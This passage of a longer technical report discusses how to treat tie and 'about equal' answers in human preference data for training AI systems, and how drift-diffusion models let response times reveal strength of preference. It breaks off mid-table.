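McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested a common assumption about what ties mean. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while the other 60 people had to choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 comparisons.

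If people flip a coin only when they have no preference at all, then counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should give the same result as forcing a choice. If the people who flip would otherwise divide in the same way as everyone else, then deleting the flips should give the same result. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. In this table, the majority patient in each comparison is the one who got more votes:

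| | Share of votes for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Free choices, deleting coin flips | 89% |
| Free choices, counting each flip as half a vote | 77% |

To match the forced group, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the majority patient. So most people who wanted to flip a coin seem to have had a slight preference that they didn't want to act on. McElfresh and colleagues' significance tests overstate how certain the differences are because they treat each person's 15 votes as independent.

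These results are evidence that exact equality is not the only reason for a tie, and they fit a threshold quite well. In the free group, 62% of all answers favoured the majority patient and 8% favoured the other. Putting these figures into the Rao–Kupper formulas gives a gap of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 1. With the same gap and no threshold, 81% of people would choose the majority patient, close to the 83% who did when forced to choose. Davidson's model predicts 89%, because it leaves the odds between the patients unchanged when ties are removed. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences among the 15 queries and among the people who answered them.

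The threshold model does much worse on the comparison with the most coin flips. When forced to choose, 54 of 60 people (90%) picked the same patient. When allowed to flip a coin instead, 35 of 62 (56%) did. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 90% majority implies a gap of 2.2, at which a threshold of 1 would produce ties only 19% of the time. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that could produce this result. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when forced, but most would rather flip a coin. Like Slovic's participants, they can nearly all agree on a tiebreaker without thinking it very important.

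A system that learned only from forced answers would turn away the heavier drinker nearly every time. If people could also answer "about equal", its developers would see that most people don't want one extra drink to decide who gets a kidney.

### Testing the causes of indecision

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared possible explanations of why people flip a coin. Another 132 people each answered 40 randomly generated comparisons. They left out the 26 people who never flipped a coin, fitted models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested the models on the other half. Each model gives a separate score to each possible answer (choosing the first patient, choosing the second or flipping a coin) and treats higher-scoring answers as more likely.

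| The person flips a coin when... | People for whom this model was best |
|---|---|
| The two patients are close in utility | 29 of 106 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The two patients are far apart in utility | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, though it fitted others badly. A standard choice model fitted five people best, and random answering fitted one.

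Closeness was therefore the best model for more people than any of the other four explanations, but not for a majority. Flipping a coin between two patients with high utility would make sense for someone who dislikes turning away a patient with a strong claim. Flipping a coin when one patient has much higher utility is harder to explain, and McElfresh and colleagues admit that this model seems counterintuitive.

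The data can't settle which explanation is true for a particular person, because each model had only 20 answers to learn from and the models performed about equally well. The model based on closeness typically assigned a probability of about 43% to the answer a person actually gave, compared with 44% for the model based on high utility and 41% for the standard model. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. The last explanation in the table failed, but that doesn't refute Tversky and Shafir, because it tests only one crude definition of conflict, in which a patient's worst feature relative to the other patient determines the score.

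One model predicts that people flip a coin when the patients are close, and another predicts that they do so when the patients are far apart. The two models fitted equally well for the group that had to choose a patient, so forced choices couldn't distinguish these opposite accounts of when people are undecided. When people could flip a coin, the model based on closeness did better.

"Flip a coin" is also an unusual way to word a tie. A participant may choose it because it seems fair, or because they don't want to be responsible for who gets the kidney. Those motives give less reason to press "about equal", and none of these experiments shows how often people would press it instead. Wording made a large difference in the experiments on randomisation that Agranov and Ortoleva reviewed.

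### Whether to offer a way out

The main argument for offering a tie or an abstention is that people without a preference otherwise have to invent one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues argue that letting people say "I don't know" could help researchers measure people's views more accurately, and suggest letting them return to such questions later.

Survey researchers have long objected that offering an easy answer such as "I don't know" invites people not to think. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports nine experiments on this question in three household surveys. People were more likely to say they had no opinion if they had less education, if the question came later in the survey, or if they were making little effort. Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the people who would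 have chosen it were answering at random. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve the data and may hide some real opinions.

The kidney experiment partly supports them, because the people who wanted to flip a coin seem to have leaned towards one patient. The headset experiment gives only weak evidence against them, since most of the extra consistency in the free group disappears after adjusting for the smaller number of choices. Neither experiment supports the idea that forced answers from undecided people are mostly random.

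But consistent choices can hide how weak a preference is. If someone always chooses the patient who has one drink fewer, a researcher who records only those choices will greatly overestimate how much one drink matters. Forcing a choice is reasonable if an analyst needs only a rough ranking, but if the results will influence decisions that depend on the strength of a preference, the analyst needs to know when people consider the difference unimportant.

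The follow-up question that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used in their first experiment offers a compromise. The respondent picks an option, then says whether they preferred it or could just as well have picked the other. The analyst learns which way the person leans and whether they care. Answering "both equally good" takes as many clicks as stating a preference, so the respondent saves less effort by pretending to be indifferent. The extra question adds mental effort to every query, but asking it after only some of them would reduce that burden.

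An abstention button is still useful in this design, because someone who can't play one of the videos or doesn't understand a medical question has no slight preference to report. The interface can offer a short menu of reasons, such as "I can't see a difference", "I'd need to know more" and "I can't weigh these against each other". It can also include occasional queries with an obvious answer, because a respondent who says "about equal" to those probably isn't trying.

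### Training on ties

A developer who has collected ties can delete them, count each one as half a win for each option, or use a model that assigns them a probability. Suppose the true gap is 2, people produce ties as in the tables above, and the developer has plenty of answers. These are the gaps that the developer would estimate:

| Treatment | If people follow Rao–Kupper | If people follow Davidson |
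|---|---|---|
| Delete the ties | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Count half a win each way | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Use the model people follow | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gap in both cases, because it assumes that a respondent who says "about equal" would choose each option half of the time if forced. But under both models, a respondent who says this at a gap of 2 would usually choose A. The kidney votes follow the pattern in the Rao–Kupper column. Deleting ties makes the majority too large, and counting them as half-votes makes it too small.

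Under the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1, deleting ties inflates a gap of 0.5 by 45% and a gap of 2 by 37%, whereas changing every gap by the same factor would preserve the ranking of options. Thresholds can also differ between people, so once ties are deleted, a person who often says "about equal" would seem to have stronger preferences than someone who rarely does, even if their utilities were identical.

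Deleting ties wastes information as well. The developer loses the comparisons in which people found the options close, so the training data contain less evidence of small gaps. In a tie-aware model, training on a tie pulls the two estimated utilities together. The pull in the Rao–Kupper model is proportional to P(A) − P(B), so a tie hardly changes the estimates if they are already close, and changes them a lot if the model predicted a clear winner. A definite answer also changes the estimates more than it would under the Bradley–Terry rule, since the respondent could have said "about equal".

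*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), an influential early paper on training AI systems from comparisons, handled "equally good" and "can't compare" answers differently. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and said which they preferred, that the clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a win for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. This distinction makes sense, because treating "I can't compare these" as a tie would teach the system that the clips have the same utility. But half-wins still make the estimated gap in utility too small if people call clips equal when one is slightly better.

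Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues used the threshold model in simulations of four robot tasks. The simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "About Equal", since they no longer had to choose between options they couldn't tell apart. Learning from the ties instead of discarding them improved results in three tasks and made little difference in the fourth. The tie option also helped when each simulated user had a different threshold that the robot wasn't given, though less than when the robot was given the threshold.

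However, the simulated users followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so the simulations show only that the method works if people behave like the model. When Bıyık and colleagues recruited real people, they gave them only forced choices, so they didn't test the threshold model on people who might press "About Equal" for reasons the model leaves out.

Some researchers were still deleting ties in 2026. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded "about the same" answers, which made up 18% of participants' judgments, from its reward model. It also excluded "slightly better" answers, because people were less consistent when they repeated those judgments. The remaining 291 of 821 judgments gave the model cleaner examples of what people like and dislike, but it did not learn when people have no preference.

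That would have been useful here. An automatic screening step had selected pairs in which personal details made one answer substantially different from the other, so participants who said "about the same" were probably not looking at two nearly identical texts. Some may have noticed the personal details and decided that they added nothing. A developer who knew when this happens could leave personal details out of those answers and protect users' privacy without making the answers worse.

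How to treat these answers depends on why people decline to choose. If they see the options clearly and find them about equally good, a tie-aware model is the best choice. If they can't see a difference, the same model can describe their answers, but the estimated gap reflects what they noticed. Two robot movements that look identical, for example, may still differ in how hard they press on a glass. Answers from people who can't compare the options or lack information should not move the estimated utilities closer together. The developer can set those queries aside and ask them again with more detail. If a respondent is declining to choose to avoid the effort of comparing, the developer should check their other answers too.

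When an interface offers only one button for all of this, the developer has to guess what users meant by it. An easy check is to give other people a sample of the same pairs as forced choices, as McElfresh and colleagues did. If those people divide evenly, counting each tie as half a win for each option will do little harm. If they clearly favor one option, the ties hide either a weak preference or a shared tiebreaker, and asking whether the difference matters can help show which.

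## Why response time reflects strength of preference

An "about equal" button gives an analyst information about strength of preference, but it also gives respondents one more thing to decide. An analyst can record response time without asking them to do anything extra. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop that keeps recommending products to people who skip almost all of them. Their choices don't show which products they came close to buying. But if someone hesitates before skipping a lamp and skips a rug at once, the shop can guess that they liked the lamp better.

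This guess depends on people taking longer over close choices. The drift-diffusion model gives a possible reason for this and predicts how much longer they should take.

### Evidence drifting towards a boundary

Suppose the household robot shows its user two movements, A and B, and let u be the utility of A minus the utility of B. The model treats the user's deliberation as a running total of evidence:

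1. The total starts at zero, once the user has taken in both movements.
2. It drifts at a rate of u. In one unit of time it rises by u on average, or falls if B is better.
3. Random noise pushes it up and down as it drifts. Over one unit of time, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.
4. If the total reaches a, the user chooses A. If it reaches −a first, they choose B. The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence they require.

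With a gap of 0.5, the noise outweighs the drift at first, but drift grows in proportion to time, while noise grows only with the square root of time. Without boundaries, the total would have a 31% chance of being on the wrong side of zero after one unit of time, but only a 16% chance after four. Someone with a higher boundary therefore answers more slowly but more consistently.

The model gives simple formulas for the choice and the average decision time:

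P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

mean decision time = a × tanh(au) / u

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the gap is zero, the mean decision time is a².

The choice formula follows from a symmetry. Flipping any path of evidence that ends at a gives a path that ends at −a after the same time. With a drift of u, the original path is exp(2au) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes. The odds of choosing A over B are therefore exp(2au) to 1, which is the Bradley–Terry rule with a scale of 2a. As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, an analyst who ignores the times is left with that rule.

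The average total at the moment of choice equals the drift rate u multiplied by the mean decision time. The total is a when the user chooses A and −a when they choose B, so its average is a × (P(A) − P(B)), which equals a × tanh(au). Dividing by u gives a mean decision time of a × tanh(au) / u.

The same symmetry implies that, for a given gap and boundary, respondents should take just as long, on average, to pick the worse option as to pick the better one.

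### What time adds to a choice

This table shows what the model predicts for someone with a boundary of 1:

| Gap | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time | Answers faster than 0.25 | Answers slower than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 9% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 40% | 1% |

At gaps of 2 and 3, the respondent picks the better option nearly every time, so choices hardly distinguish the two gaps. But the mean decision time falls by almost a third from the smaller gap to the larger. An analyst who knows the boundary and wants a difference of two standard errors needs about 335 answers to each query to tell the gaps apart from choices alone, but only about 25 from decision times alone.

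Distinguishing a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.5, however, takes fewer answers with choices than with decision times, about 33 to each query compared with about 850. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* likewise finds that decision times help most when preferences are strong and add little when preferences are weak.

An analyst can also infer more from a single slow answer than from a single fast one. Response times above 1 are about 40 times as common at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 3, but response times below 0.25 are only about four times as common at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0. This is because noise can produce a fast answer at any gap by chance, but a slow answer at a large gap requires the noise to cancel a strong drift for a long time.

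Differences in caution make response times harder to compare between people. Doubling the boundary makes a person four times as slow when the gap is zero. Someone with a boundary of 2 takes 1.00 on average at a gap of 2, the same as someone with a boundary of 1 who has no preference. An analyst who had only their times would think their preferences were equally strong. The analyst could distinguish them by their choices, because the more cautious person would pick the same option almost every time and the other would pick each option equally often.

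Response times also seem to distinguish Ana and Ben, the robot users whose choices look identical. In this model, Ana's scale of 5 means a boundary of 2.5, and Ben's scale of 1 means one of 0.5. When they compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, the gap is 0.2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Both pick the slower speed 73% of the time, but Ana's mean decision time is 5.8 and Ben's is 0.23, so Ben is 25 times as fast.

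But the formulas assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Suppose Ben still cares five times as much about speed as Ana does, but his evidence is also five times as noisy and his boundary is 12.5. He will then make the same choices as Ana and take the same time over them, because multiplying the gap, the noise and the boundary by the same number doesn't change choices or response times. Response time can separate a person's caution from their strength of preference, but comparing strength between people still requires an assumption about how noisy their evidence is.

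### Slow answers to close questions

Researchers noticed long ago that people take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, cite a 1937 study by Dashiell in which people picked their favourite colours. People are also slower to judge which of two lines is longer, or which of two numbers is larger, when the two are close. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) found that one model could link speed and accuracy in such perceptual judgments.

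In *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, Moffatt (2005) tested the idea on choices between lotteries. Moffatt estimated each participant's risk aversion from their choices, worked out how close they were to indifference on each problem, and then modelled their response times. People took significantly longer on problems where they were close to indifference, even when the model allowed for complexity, financial incentives and experience. Moffatt measured closeness without using response times, so the result isn't true by definition.

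People don't know that two options are close until they have thought about them, and in the drift-diffusion model they stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. The model therefore predicts that people think longest when the options are close, which may seem wasteful because those choices matter least. Swait and Adamowicz assumed that people do the reverse.

In *The allocation of time in decision-making* (2009), Chabris, Laibson and colleagues built a model on this reasoning. They asked people to make 27 choices between money now and more money later, with real payments. The model explained 54% of the variance in average decision times. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual decision times, so the model would presumably explain less of their variance.

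These studies predict a person's response times from their preferences. For response times to be useful for measuring preferences, we also have to be able to infer preferences from them.

### Inferring preferences from times alone

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who would both rather have $40 in two weeks than $25 today. Anne answers in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne is probably more patient than Bob, because the choice seems to have been easier for her.

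A researcher who had only the response times could not tell whether Anne found the choice easy because she was very patient or very impatient. Asking another question with the later payment raised to $50 can settle this. The choice gets easier for a patient person, who should answer faster, and harder for an impatient person, who should answer more slowly.

Konovalov and Krajbich tried to recover people's preferences this way in several experiments, without using their choices. For choices about delayed payments, they described impatience with a discount rate, k, where a payment delayed by D days loses value like this:

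present value = amount / (1 + k × D)

Someone with a k of 0.02 would be indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days, since 40 / 1.6 = 25. Each question therefore has a value of k at which a person would be indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich averaged these values over the slowest tenth of each person's answers. If a person hesitates most over questions with values around 0.02, their own k is probably about 0.02.

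They used the same method to estimate how much people disliked losses and unequal payments, and compared the results with estimates from choices:

| Choice | People | Questions each | Time limit | Correlation between estimates from times and from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure amount or a 50/50 gamble | 39 | 276 | None | 0.64 |
| $25 now or a larger amount later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds | 0.71 |
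| Sharing money when ahead of the other person | 30 | 72 | 10 seconds | 0.56 |
| Sharing money when behind the other person | 30 | 48 | 10 seconds | 0.44 |

All four correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation between people. Response times alone can therefore give a rough ranking of people. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* reports a closer match, with nearly identical discount rates estimated from choices and from response times.

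Konovalov and Krajbich also fitted the full drift-diffusion model to the response times, assuming everyone had the same boundary and non-decision time. The model did worse than the simple method in all four cases, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.57. They suggest that it has too many unknowns to estimate without choices or many answers.

Response times can be most useful when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In another experiment, 61 people answered 30 questions, starting with whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. The choices alone could only divide people into the 44 who refused and the 17 who accepted. But among those who refused, people who answered faster tended to show more aversion to losses across all 30 questions, with a correlation of 0.43. Those who accepted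 showed a similar pattern, but there were too few of them to be sure.

The simplest evidence comes from repeated questions. In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice:

| | Typical time for answers they later repeated | Typical time for answers they later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Money now or later | 1.17 seconds | 1.36 seconds |
| Sure amount or gamble | 1.40 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

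This comparison doesn't depend on any estimate of utility. A slow answer warned that the same person might choose differently next time.

Slow answers remained a warning sign after Konovalov and Krajbich accounted for the estimated gap between the options. The basic model doesn't predict this, because once the gap and boundary are fixed, its response times don't depend on which option the person chooses. They offer two explanations. The estimated gap only approximates how hard the person found the question on that occasion, so a slow answer can still indicate that the choice was close. People may also start out leaning towards the kind of option they usually favour, such as a gamble, so that choosing against this habit takes more evidence and more time.

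### Predicting new choices

If response times contain information about preferences, they should improve predictions of choices that the analyst hasn't seen. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) compared the usual logistic model of choice with a drift-diffusion model that also used response times. According to Konovalov and Krajbich, the drift-diffusion model predicted food choices better. The simple drift-diffusion model has the same choice rule as the logistic model, so its advantage presumably comes from the response times.

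*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a similar comparison in several consumer choice experiments. The drift-diffusion model again predicted better, and the improvement was greater for new people than for new choices by the same people. This makes sense if response times mainly help measure strength of preference. An analyst who has seen many of a person's choices can often predict their next one, but predicting for strangers depends more on how strongly other people felt.

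### Preferences without an assumed noise distribution

So far, the analyst has had to assume how noise behaves. This assumption can affect even the conclusion about which option a person prefers. Suppose someone picks A over B 60% of the time. They may still value B more, if A seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 2 on the other 40%. A's average perceived advantage is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B has the higher utility if the noise averages out to zero. Observing more choices can't rule this out, because a choice shows only which option seemed better, not by how much.

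In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that response times can help reveal which option a person prefers when their answers are inconsistent. They assume that a person answers faster when the gap they perceive between the options at that moment is larger, without specifying how much faster. In the example, every answer for B would then be faster than every answer for A, so an analyst should be suspicious of the 60% majority for A.

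An analyst can trust the majority if the following condition holds for every possible time limit t:

P(A) × share of A answers faster than t ≥ P(B) × share of B answers faster than t

The condition is that, for any time limit t, the person chose A within t at least as often as B. Answers are faster than t when the perceived gap between A and B is larger than a certain size, so the condition means that gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average gap then can't favour B, however the noise is distributed.

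Suppose again that a person chooses A 60% of the time, and that 10% of their A answers take less than a second. These quick A answers make up 6% of all answers. If 15% of the B answers are that quick, they also make up 6% of all answers, and the condition still holds at one second. If 20% of the B answers are that quick, they make up 8%, and the condition fails. The analyst then can't conclude that the person prefers either option without a further assumption.

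The condition has a practical advantage for long texts because it compares answers to the same query, so the texts are equally long whichever answer the person gives. But the person has to answer the query many times, and people tend to answer repeats faster.

Response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared with each other, if the noise is symmetric. Suppose they choose A over a reference option, R, 80% of the time, and B over R 60% of the time. With symmetric noise, the perceived gap is larger than the true gap half of the time. Half of all answers comparing A with R are therefore choices of A that are faster than the response time corresponding to the true gap. Since 80% of the answers are choices of A, this response time is the 62.5th percentile of the times for those choices (0.5 / 0.8). For B, it is the 83rd percentile (0.5 / 0.6). If these times are 2 seconds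 for A and 3 seconds for B, the shorter time for A indicates a larger gap over R, so the person prefers A to B.

Comparing average times would not be enough, because the relevant percentile depends on how often the person chose each option. The method also assumes that the same perceived gap leads to the same response time in every query, so differences in reading length are again a problem.

According to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, this method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. When they applied it to two sets of lottery choices in which people had answered the same questions repeatedly, it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices. The conventional methods they tested predicted at most 60% and 59%.

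Some of this advantage may not come from response time. The conventional methods assumed a particular shape for people's utility curves as well as for the noise, so dropping the assumption about utility may have helped. The new method also doesn't need response times when a person usually picks A over R and R over B, because those choices already rank A above B. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added a stronger assumption about noise to predict how often people would choose each option, the advantage over conventional methods disappeared.

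### Reading and comparing

Reading time can easily hide the effect of strength of preference on response time. In the experiment on delayed payments, people took 0.19 seconds longer to give answers they later reversed than answers they later repeated. At the reading pace de Langis and colleagues recorded, one extra word in a chatbot response would add more than that.

Reading time is hard to separate from decision time because people weigh up the options as they read. Subtracting a reading time estimated from word count may also be inaccurate for long responses, because people skip and reread parts of them.

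Some comparisons, like those between Shubatt and Yang's phone plans with strong trade-offs, also take longer because they are harder, even if the utility gap is the same. A drift-diffusion model can describe this by giving harder comparisons a slower drift. But then the drift rate no longer equals the utility gap, and an analyst who assumes it does will mistake a difficult comparison for a weak preference.

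People may also find different things difficult. *The determinants of decision time in an ambiguous context* (Conte, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) studied 149 people who each made 256 choices between lotteries with unknown odds. An earlier analysis had grouped the participants by the decision rule that best matched their choices. These groups took about the same time on average, but different features of the task explained their times. A single correction for complexity may therefore not suit everyone. The software made participants wait 5 seconds before answering, which could have hidden differences in decision time among people who decided sooner.

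### Caution and false inferences from speed

Slow answers tend to be less reliable, but hurrying people wouldn't necessarily make their answers more reliable. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) randomly varied the cost of time participants spent choosing between lotteries. When time cost more, participants chose the inferior lottery more often, and the boundaries in the fitted drift-diffusion model were lower.

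The model can explain both findings. A small gap makes answers slower and less consistent, while a high boundary makes them slower and more consistent. One person's slow answers will therefore be less reliable if their times vary mainly because some queries are closer than others, but slow respondents will be more reliable if times vary mainly because some people are more careful. A developer who discards slow answers without checking which explanation applies could remove the most careful annotators.

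Anything that changes caution can therefore look like a change in strength of preference. Annotators paid per answer have more reason to hurry than those paid by the hour, so they may seem to have stronger preferences if the analyst looks only at response times. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, describe the same problem in research on ability, where the trade-off between speed and accuracy can hide how good people are at a task. They recommend models such as drift-diffusion because these use both speed and accuracy to separate ability from caution.

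Researchers can also mistake an easy decision for an instinctive one. Suppose people in an experiment can give up $1 so that someone else gets $10. Most would probably find this an easy decision, and those who share might decide faster than those who keep the money. A researcher might then conclude that generosity is instinctive and selfishness takes thought. But if sharing had cost $10 and given the other person $1, the quick answers would probably have been the selfish ones. The difference in speed may therefore reflect only the amounts the researcher chose. White and Kitchen (2022) use the term "reverse-inference problem" for this kind of reasoning, which infers a mental process from performance on a task.

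### Practice, guesses and distractions

Konovalov and Krajbich left the 61-person experiment out of their estimates from response times alone, because people usually get faster as a session goes on. The experiment's software used each person's earlier answers to choose the next gamble, so later gambles tended to be closer to indifference. This should have slowed people down, while practice sped them up. A robot that adapts its questions to what it has learned will have the same difficulty, but it can randomise the order of some queries to estimate the effect of practice separately.

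Distractions make preferences look weaker. Suppose a respondent has a boundary of 1 and a gap of 3, but looks at their phone for 10 units of time during 5% of answers. Their mean response time, excluding non-decision time, rises from 0.33 to 0.83. An analyst who fitted the model to this mean would infer a gap of about 0.8. Using the median would largely avoid the error. The method based on the slowest tenth of answers is especially vulnerable, because distractions would affect about half of those answers.

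Guessing has the opposite effect, because someone who clicks without looking answers quickly, and a single quick answer looks like a strong preference. But over many queries their choices will be close to random, which can't happen if their preferences are strong. The drift-diffusion model can account for quick, inconsistent answers by giving the person a low boundary. An occasional guess by a careful respondent is harder to spot, since no single boundary describes both the guesses and the careful answers.

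### Boundaries that fall with time

The basic model assumes that a person requires the same amount of evidence to choose after a minute as after a second. *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* summarises the theory that this amount should stay constant if people know in advance how much the options differ in value, and fall over time if they don't.

If someone knows that one of two options is better by exactly 1, but not which one, a given amount of evidence justifies the same confidence however long it took to arrive. But people who compare two unfamiliar options usually don't know how much better one is than the other. Echenique and colleagues describe an account by Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki in which people learn about the options from noisy signals and lose a constant amount of utility for each moment they wait.

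Suppose a person expects gaps to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If their evidence reaches 1 after 0.2 units of time, their best estimate of the gap is 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.83. If it takes 5 units of time to reach 1, their best estimate is 1 / (5 + 1), or 0.17. After a long wait, they have learned that the options are probably close, so they have little to gain by thinking further and should settle for less evidence.

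A falling boundary makes late answers less reliable, even among answers to the same query. With a gap of 0.5, someone picks the better option 73% of the time when their boundary is 1, but only 62% of the time once it has dropped to 0.5. This could also explain why people in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments were more likely to reverse their slow answers, although varying difficulty or a habitual leaning could produce the same pattern.

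A falling boundary also means that answers no longer follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly when response times are ignored. They are a mixture of answers at different scales, with a lower scale for later answers. An analyst who assumes a constant boundary may therefore misjudge how strong preferences are. The analyst is less likely to get the direction of a preference wrong, because, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note, drift-diffusion models with constant or falling boundaries always satisfy the condition from *Time Will Tell*.

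### Where the model fails

Boag et al. (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, emphasise that conclusions from a model of this kind depend on a close match between its assumptions and the task. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice*, tested this match for choices between gambles, using 14 public datasets totalling 199,157 choices by 1,388 people. Their version of the model took its drift rates from prospect theory.

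The datasets varied considerably in whether people answered faster when their preferences were stronger, and the model fitted better where they did. The fit was satisfactory when people chose between two lotteries that each had more than one non-zero outcome, but rather poor when they accepted or rejected a single offer or chose between simple lotteries.

This is awkward for the online shop, where people either buy a product or skip it. Hellmann and Pachur studied gambles, so their result may not apply to shopping. Still, it gives the shop's developers reason to check whether hesitation predicts later purchases before they rely on hesitation as a measure.

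The result also seems to conflict with Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, which used simple gambles and offers of delayed payment that people accepted or rejected. But those experiments relied on only part of the model. A slow answer can show that a choice is close as long as people slow down near indifference, whereas the full model also has to predict how much they slow down and how their response times are distributed. A dataset could show this slowing and still fit the model badly, which may be why Konovalov and Krajbich got better results from the slowest tenth of answers than from the full model.

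Hellmann and Pachur also estimated people's preferences from choices alone and compared these estimates with the ones that used response times. Agreement between the two sets ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though the model sometimes described the times poorly. This suggests that a model can fit the times badly without ruining the estimates. But the two sets may also have agreed because the choices largely determined both, in which case agreement is a poor test of whether the times helped. A better test would be to compare how well the model predicts new choices with and without the times.

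Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a fuller account of response times would need to include how people gather information as well as how they decide. Such an account would matter even more for annotators who compare long texts.

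## Estimating preferences from choices and response times together

Fitting a full drift-diffusion model combines choices and response times in a single estimate of utility, but the usual methods are too slow for a robot or shop that has to update its estimates while the user waits. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* introduced a faster method for bandit problems. It studies the version in which a system has a limited total time to ask preference queries and must then name the option the respondent values most.

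### Dividing choices by times

Count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, with u for the utility gap and a for the boundary, the average choice is tanh(au) and the mean decision time is a × tanh(au) / u. Dividing one by the other leaves a simple ratio:

average choice / mean decision time = u / a

Suppose a user answers two queries ten times each and always chooses A:

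| | Chose A | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second query | 10 of 10 | 0.33 | 3 |

The choices alone can't show which gap is larger. They don't even give a finite estimate of either gap, because the Bradley–Terry rule reaches 100% only when the gap is infinite. A common fix is to treat ten out of ten as 95%, which makes the scale times the gap equal 2.9 for both queries. The ratios, however, suggest that the second gap is one and a half times the first. But with only ten answers per query, chance variation in the times would put the gaps in the wrong order about once in ten tries if the true gaps are 2 and 3 and the boundary is 1.

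The ratio measures the gap in units of the boundary, which is enough to rank one person's options as long as their boundary stays the same across queries.

A system can't ask every possible query ten times, so it needs to use the answers to one query to learn about others. The usual approach is to describe each option by its features and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose that in the first query above, robot movement A is 1 metre per second slower than B. In the second, A is again 1 metre per second slower and also stays 10 centimetres further from obstacles. Then the slower speed is worth 2, and the extra distance is worth the remaining 1.

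The robot can now predict the answer to a query it has never asked. If A is 1 metre per second faster than B but stays 30 centimetres further from obstacles, the predicted ratio is −2 + 3 = 1, so the robot predicts that the user will choose A. A robot that had only the choices and used the 95% fix would calculate two equal gaps, give distance no weight, and predict B. When there are more queries than features, linear regression finds the weights that best fit the ratios.

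### When times help

How much the times help depends on the strength of preference. This table shows roughly how many answers an analyst needs to estimate the gap in a single query with a standard error of 0.2, if the boundary is known to be 1:

| True gap | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 27 |
| 1 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 350 | 52 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 75 |

The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with ten options, five features and 50 queries. Using response times greatly improved the system's chance of finding the best option when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, response times helped little but did no harm. With choices alone, strengthening every preference helped at first but eventually made the system worse at finding the best option.

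The researchers then tested the system using three datasets of human choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between gambles on which food they would receive, and in another, 31 people compared snacks with a reference snack. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, and the system learned from new answers generated by the fitted model instead of the recorded ones. The system made fewer errors on all three datasets when it used response times. The tests therefore show that the method works for people with realistic preferences and boundaries who behave exactly as the model predicts. They can't show how well it works for people who get distracted or who slow down for reasons other than a close choice.

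Using total response time instead of decision time made little difference in these tests, because adding a constant to every time shrinks the large ratios most but keeps them in order. With a boundary of 1 and a non-decision time of 0.37, gaps of 0.5, 2 and 3 produce ratios of about 0.36, 1.13 and 1.42. These ratios are good enough for a system that only needs to find someone's favourite snack. The system would have much more trouble with chatbot responses, because the time people take to read them varies.

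### One answer to each query

Chatbot developers often have only one answer to a given query from a given annotator. It is tempting to divide each choice by its own decision time and average the results, but this exaggerates preferences because very quick answers produce huge ratios. With a boundary of 1, the averages would be:

| True gap | Average of the individual ratios |
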